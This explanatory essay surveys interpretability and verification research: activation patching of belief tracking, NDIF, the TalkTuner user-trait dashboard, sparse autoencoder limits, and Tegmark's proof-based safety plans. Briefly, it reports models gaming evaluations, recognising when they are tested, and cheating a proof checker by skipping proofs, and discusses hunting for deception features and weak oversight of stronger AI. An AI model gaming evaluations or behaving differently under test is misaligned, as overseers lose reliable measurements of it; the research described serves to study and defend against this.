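In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used NNsight to study how models track what characters in a story believe. They studied Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and a smaller Chinese model, Qwen2.5-14B. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

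Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, as first or second. To answer a question, the model would work out which drink it needs, say the first, and only then retrieve the word. To test this, they ran the model on pairs of stories and copied activations from one run into the other at the last token before the answer, which was a colon. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

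In one pair, the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The other story has different drinks, and its right answer is tea, the first one mentioned. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers. When the researchers copied activations from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases of this kind, so by that stage the activations held the word itself. When they copied from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

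The "beer" result is strong evidence because the hypothesis predicted it, while the simpler explanation that the model just carries the answer forward did not. The team found the same mechanism in a second set of stories. But they tested only stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly, so the experiments explain how the model succeeds at a simple task but not why it fails at harder ones.

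### Models that outsiders can't open

NDIF can host only models whose parameters are available, and the strongest models are closed. Findings about one kind may not apply to the other. For example, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reported that Claude models could sometimes notice changes that experimenters had made to their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat this result that had no successes in 400 trials. The difference may come from Claude's size or how Anthropic trained it, and outsiders can't examine Claude's internals to find out.

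Even among open-weight models, NDIF's standard selection lags behind. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a rival tool, cites research that found that a 750-billion-parameter model gamed its evaluations and a trillion-parameter model showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. The research did not find these behaviours in smaller models. The rival tool is built for models as large as those two, but it is less flexible than NNsight.

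Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed a way to inspect closed models without releasing their parameters. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot recall them. Bau's example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual images of children after its release. But if a company publishes nothing, outside scientists cannot scrutinize the model independently. Under Bau's proposal, the company or a neutral third party would host the model securely, and researchers would send their experiments to it, as they do with NDIF.

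The host would also limit how much data users could download. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take them 400 days even if they downloaded nothing else, and an attentive host would notice. Most experiments need far less data, because NDIF can run the analysis on its own servers and return a few numbers.

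The limit offers less protection if thieves would accept a rough copy, because compressing each parameter to a quarter of its size would cut the 400 days to 100. A rival might also learn a good deal from activations without copying any parameters, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use access to a model's internals to find and exploit its weaknesses. NDIF hasn't really tested these defences, because anyone can already download the models it hosts. Companies have little reason to be the first to offer this kind of access, and NDIF's website still lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that expose no internal computation.

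Bau has asked the US government to help. In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, made three recommendations:

- Fund interpretability research steadily, including NDIF.
- Set up a working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write technical standards for inspecting models securely.
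- Direct the NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing resources reserved for interpretability research.

They argued that secrecy was causing the United States to lose its lead. Researchers who wanted to understand "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were studying DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI gave them no access to its own. This was a fair description of the incentives. The paper is less convincing when it promises that the right tools can resolve any "cognitive mystery" in an AI system. Access to every number in a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand them. Its authors also had an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

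The government has since moved in this direction, though there is no evidence that the paper was the reason. In June 2026 the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced AI Forge, a university forum for research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) puts funding at $750,000 to $3 million per project. Companies are also pursuing interpretability for themselves. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. Neither development requires companies to give outside scientists access to their models.

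### Showing users what a chatbot infers about them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a Harvard dashboard for people who don't run experiments themselves. The team, supervised by Viégas and Wattenberg, built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. Beside the chat window, the dashboard shows the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, updated as the conversation continues.

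The estimates come from probes. For each category, such as "older adult", a probe takes the 5,120 activations *x* that represent the latest token at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *θ* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding weights that give high probabilities for users in the category and low ones for other users.

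Training the probes requires conversations with users whose traits are known. The team found no suitable collection, so it had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users of each type. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the users' traits from the text. Its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably judge education. To take a reading of age, the system adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the last token. On generated conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

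Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes read. They shifted the activations at ten layers along a probe's direction and looked for changes in the answers. Boddy and Joseph later adopted this method for their agency sliders. Chen's team wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, for instance one with the model set to "male" and one with it set to "female". GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was which for 80% to 93% of the questions, depending on the trait. With a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message, it did so for 93% to 100%, although these probes were slightly worse at reading the traits. The most accurate probe is therefore not always the best one for steering, which is also relevant to the agency sliders.

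Users steer the chatbot by clicking an arrow next to a trait, which sets the trait to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. In one case, the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii and first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, 16 of them students or researchers. Each asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a different version of the chatbot for each task: a plain one, one that displayed the estimates, and one that also had the controls. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is well below the probes' scores on invented conversations, perhaps because traits are less obvious in what real people write than in text from role-playing models. Across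 all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got eight days after setting the status to low. Three got fuller answers when they set the gender to male. Participants wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), although five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred and seven worried about privacy. The group was too small and too educated for these figures to estimate what the public wants, but they can guide designers. When the dashboard was wrong about a user, the chatbot often made the same mistake, such as suggesting dresses to a man whom the dashboard listed as female. This offers some reassurance that the probes were picking up what the chatbot had inferred.

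In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg led a workshop with Zittrain at the Berkman Klein Center on TalkTuner's policy implications. Participants asked when the risk of reinforcing bias or enabling misuse might outweigh the benefits of this kind of transparency. The Center does not report an agreed answer.

The user study suggests how bias could get worse. The man who was offered dresses would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men, and a control that gives people the stereotypes they like may entrench those stereotypes. One participant pointed out that a poor user might have to select "low status" by hand to get suitable advice, which is humiliating in a way that a silent guess is not.

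Three participants feared that advertisers would get the estimates. A company that runs a chatbot could also apply the same probes to users' conversations without showing them the dashboard. It could even secretly pin a trait, so that users it took to be rich saw only expensive flights. Hiding the dashboard from users would prevent neither practice and would make both harder for them to discover.

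## Can AI models be explained well enough to prove them safe?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, and the methods for explaining one still miss much of what it does. But AI models have become good at writing proofs about ordinary software. Max Tegmark's group at MIT has worked on both explanation and proof, and researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have studied the limits of sparse autoencoders, a popular method of explanation.

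### Listing a model's concepts

A probe like TalkTuner's finds only what its makers thought to look for and had labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that converts a model's activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

*z* = *g*(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

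Training sets the numbers in *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that the rebuilt activations *x̂* come close to the originals while few features are active. The function *g* turns off the rest. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so the autoencoder describes the model's computation as a sum of a few directions.

Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept the model uses. They have found features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases. With a complete list of features, a safety team could search a model for signs of deception without knowing what form the deception would take, and could try switching off the relevant features.

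It is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because there is no known list of a real model's concepts to compare them with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task, training probes. The two lead authors were in Tegmark's group, Tegmark advised, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda was the senior author. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of the work used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Ordinary probes used the model's activations directly, while the autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

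The team expected features to help most when the data were poor, so it tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with very uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, sets with up to half the labels flipped, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

If researchers try enough autoencoders, one will beat the ordinary probes by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and Engels simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on a validation set, then tests it on fresh data. They checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices raised the test score. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or uneven data either. Validation scores would be unreliable for flipped labels and altered texts,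 so the team compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the kind of probe TalkTuner uses. The autoencoder probe was no better with flipped labels and often worse on altered texts.

In one failure, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" tracked something closer to an English expression than to a concept. It detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.64 on French translations and did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all.

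Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a small advantage when they used features from the whole text instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing autoencoder probes with weak ordinary ones.

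For a safety team with labelled examples of the behaviour it fears, the ordinary probe is the better first choice. The study is less decisive about dangers nobody has labelled, which were the main reason for wanting autoencoders. In one test, a single autoencoder feature picked out sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the feature judged the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately.

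### Concepts that an autoencoder misses

Autoencoder designs differ mainly in the function *g*. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of design limits which concepts an autoencoder can find. All four authors were at Harvard, two of them at the Kempner Institute.

In the common ReLU design, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can isolate a concept at the edge of that space but not one surrounded by others. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of features, *k*, active, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, but real concepts seem to vary in how many they need. Earlier research found that language models represent truth along a single direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

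The team first tested this on artificial data whose concepts it knew. It placed clusters of points on a plane, including some that no straight line could separate from the rest, and scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well it matched one cluster. ReLU features scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. In a second test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* exceeded the number of dimensions.

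Hindupur and Lubana's team also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose features depend on distance from reference points instead of on direction. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its features were also the best match for single concepts in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model shown ten classes of photograph. The team did not try SpaDE on a large language model. They also studied only concepts that exclude one another, such as "noun" and "verb", and not concepts that can apply together, as when a sentence is both polite and deceptive.

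An inspector who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has no such concept. The concept may have a shape that the autoencoder's design can't isolate, or it may be spread over several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which builds on the Harvard work, distinguishes two ways of capturing a curved concept like the circle of weekdays. The directions of a group of features can together contain the concept, or separate features can mark points along it. An inspector examining features one at a time could miss the concept in either case.

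Finding a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data, even though the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the data's variation. On real activations, autoencoders with part of the network fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. If partly random autoencoders can score about as well as normal ones, high scores do not prove that training has found the model's own concepts.

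### Proving things about programs instead

Tegmark's alternative does not depend on understanding a neural network while it is in use. In a 2023 manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably safe systems*, he and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that the powerful AI systems people deploy should generally not be neural networks at all. The paper has a campaigner's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", in keeping with Tegmark's role at the Future of Life Institute. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks.)

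They start from the limits of testing, which can reveal a flaw but cannot show that none remains. An AI system cleverer than its testers might find flaws they missed. Having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones may not solve this, since Tegmark's group has also estimated that such supervision often fails as the capability gap grows.

Their plan keeps neural networks for learning, which they do well. People would write a specification with AI's help, stating precisely what the finished system must and must not do. AI would then turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program and write a proof that the program meets the specification. Such a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. One existing checker is about 300 lines of code, short enough for people to read and trust. They would need to understand only the checker and the specification, even if the AI that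 wrote the proof were opaque or untrustworthy.

A program that adds two binary numbers column by column, as children add decimal numbers, can be proved correct. The specification is that for every pair of inputs, the output equals their sum. The proof shows that if the running total and the carried digit are right after one column, they are right after the next, so they are right for numbers of any length. The proof works because the program has a part that holds the carried digit and a rule for updating it.

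A neural network trained to add is an exact calculation, so in principle people can prove things about it. But nothing in its parameters is labeled as the carried digit, and a large model has billions of parameters. For a language model, it is also unclear what to prove, since nobody has a formula for an honest answer. A proof that the software running the model never crashes would not rule out the model lying.

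### From a small network to readable code

In 2024 Tegmark's group tried to extract such programs automatically. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), worked with small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, their method:

1. searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right;
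2. simplifies the network's parameters without changing its answers;
3. groups the hidden states into clusters and works out which bits or whole numbers the clusters stand for;
4. searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the network's steps, and writes them out in the programming language Python.

After a network learned binary addition, its hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the carried digit. The resulting program added numbers column by column, a method nobody had shown the network. The team then proved, partly by hand, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

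A program extracted from a network may not explain how the network works until it is simplified. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. The program first extracted from it was full of constants like 198 and 483 and was hard to follow. After simplification, the program just stored five numbers and added them up.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, and it failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 saw two ten-number lists per task, while the networks trained on thousands of examples. The team had also dropped any task that its networks could not learn perfectly. Some of the method's 30 failures came from noisy hidden states that did not form clean clusters, and others came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities,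 which the method could not handle.

Large language models are much further from being explained well enough to prove them safe. The biggest hidden state in the study had 81 numbers, while the chatbot behind TalkTuner has 5,120 activations for each token at a single layer. Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified programs to perform as well as the networks they replace, because they think a network's special strength is in learning rather than in running what it has learned. Nobody has shown this for a language model, and what such a model has learned about the world may not fit into a program that anyone could write a useful specification for.

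### AI that writes proofs

The other route to a verified program is for a language model to write both the program and its proof from scratch. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes software from a plain-English description without a proof. The team, from MIT (including Tegmark) and the Beneficial AI Foundation, assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages used to write verified software.

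One task is again binary addition. The specification requires the program to take two lists of zeros and ones and return a third whose value is their sum. The model fills in the program and the proof, and a checker accepts them or returns error messages. Models usually had five attempts. The team also screened for cheating, such as inserting a command that makes the checker skip the proof.

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
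|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to choose the steps. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, so its proofs must also deal with details such as numbers too big for their allotted memory. The models rarely had trouble writing a program but often failed to prove it correct.

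These rates are for 2025 models on tasks that usually need fewer than 100 lines of code. Models were already improving quickly. On an older test, where they are given a finished Dafny program and only have to add the hints the checker needs, the best single-model score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a person or model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the checker had accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

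A year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 test programs that exercise the libraries, and they account for more inputs than ordinary testing could ever try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof establishes that the program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

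This strongly supports one part of the 2023 argument, that AI would soon take over the work of writing proofs. No person will read all the proofs described in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, but no one needs to, because a checker can. Nor did anyone have to explain how Claude works. Tegmark and Omohundro had also suggested this use, in which an opaque AI system must supply a proof for whatever it recommends.

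This result is not directly comparable with the vericoding scores, because Anthropic's project proved one kind of property of existing software, while the benchmark requires new programs that do a particular job correctly. An image library could be proved never to crash and still turn every photograph into a black square. The proofs are about the libraries, so they provide no assurance about Claude's own behaviour.

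### What a proof leaves out

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove, a point made in *The proof is in the spec* by Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the company Runtime Verification. A checked proof shows only that a model of the system meets a specification, and either the model or the specification can be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that formally verified systems still turn out to have bugs.

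The problem is worse for "harm", which has no agreed formal definition. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that there is plenty to gain before anyone defines it. For example, they think it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proving this would be useful, since stolen AI models and hacked infrastructure are serious dangers. But a thief who talks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would succeed even though the proof was correct.

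Their boldest examples need much more than this. To stop terrorists from making a virus, they want DNA synthesis machines to run only jobs that come with a proof of safety. A rule against making anything on a list of known pathogens is easy to state but would miss a new one. Banning anything harmful to people would need a formal model of how the human body responds to every possible sequence, which biologists cannot supply.

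The same difficulty affects any proof about the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. More ordinary errors are more likely to cause trouble. Anthropic's guarantees, for instance, assume a mathematical model of a processor and operating system, so they don't cover a defective chip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose calculating how far each model could be from reality, proving that the probability of bad outcomes is below some limit, and using several sensors to check one another. These are reasonable engineering aims, which the two list as unsolved problems. Any such limit would still depend on the probabilities someone chose for the calculation.

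They also argue that people should attempt all this because nothing else can guarantee safety. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. A computer has finitely many states, so they reason that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. This is right for a fully specified machine, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the machine is unsafe. They accept that an unproved system could be safe but object that people would be betting on it, and they ask whether certainty might be worth trillions of dollars. That spending is harder to justify because a proof would not make its own assumptions certain.

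The plan also needs a way to stop people from running unproved AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only programs that come with a valid proof. They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Chips already in use don't check for proofs, so their owners could keep running any open-weight model they had downloaded.
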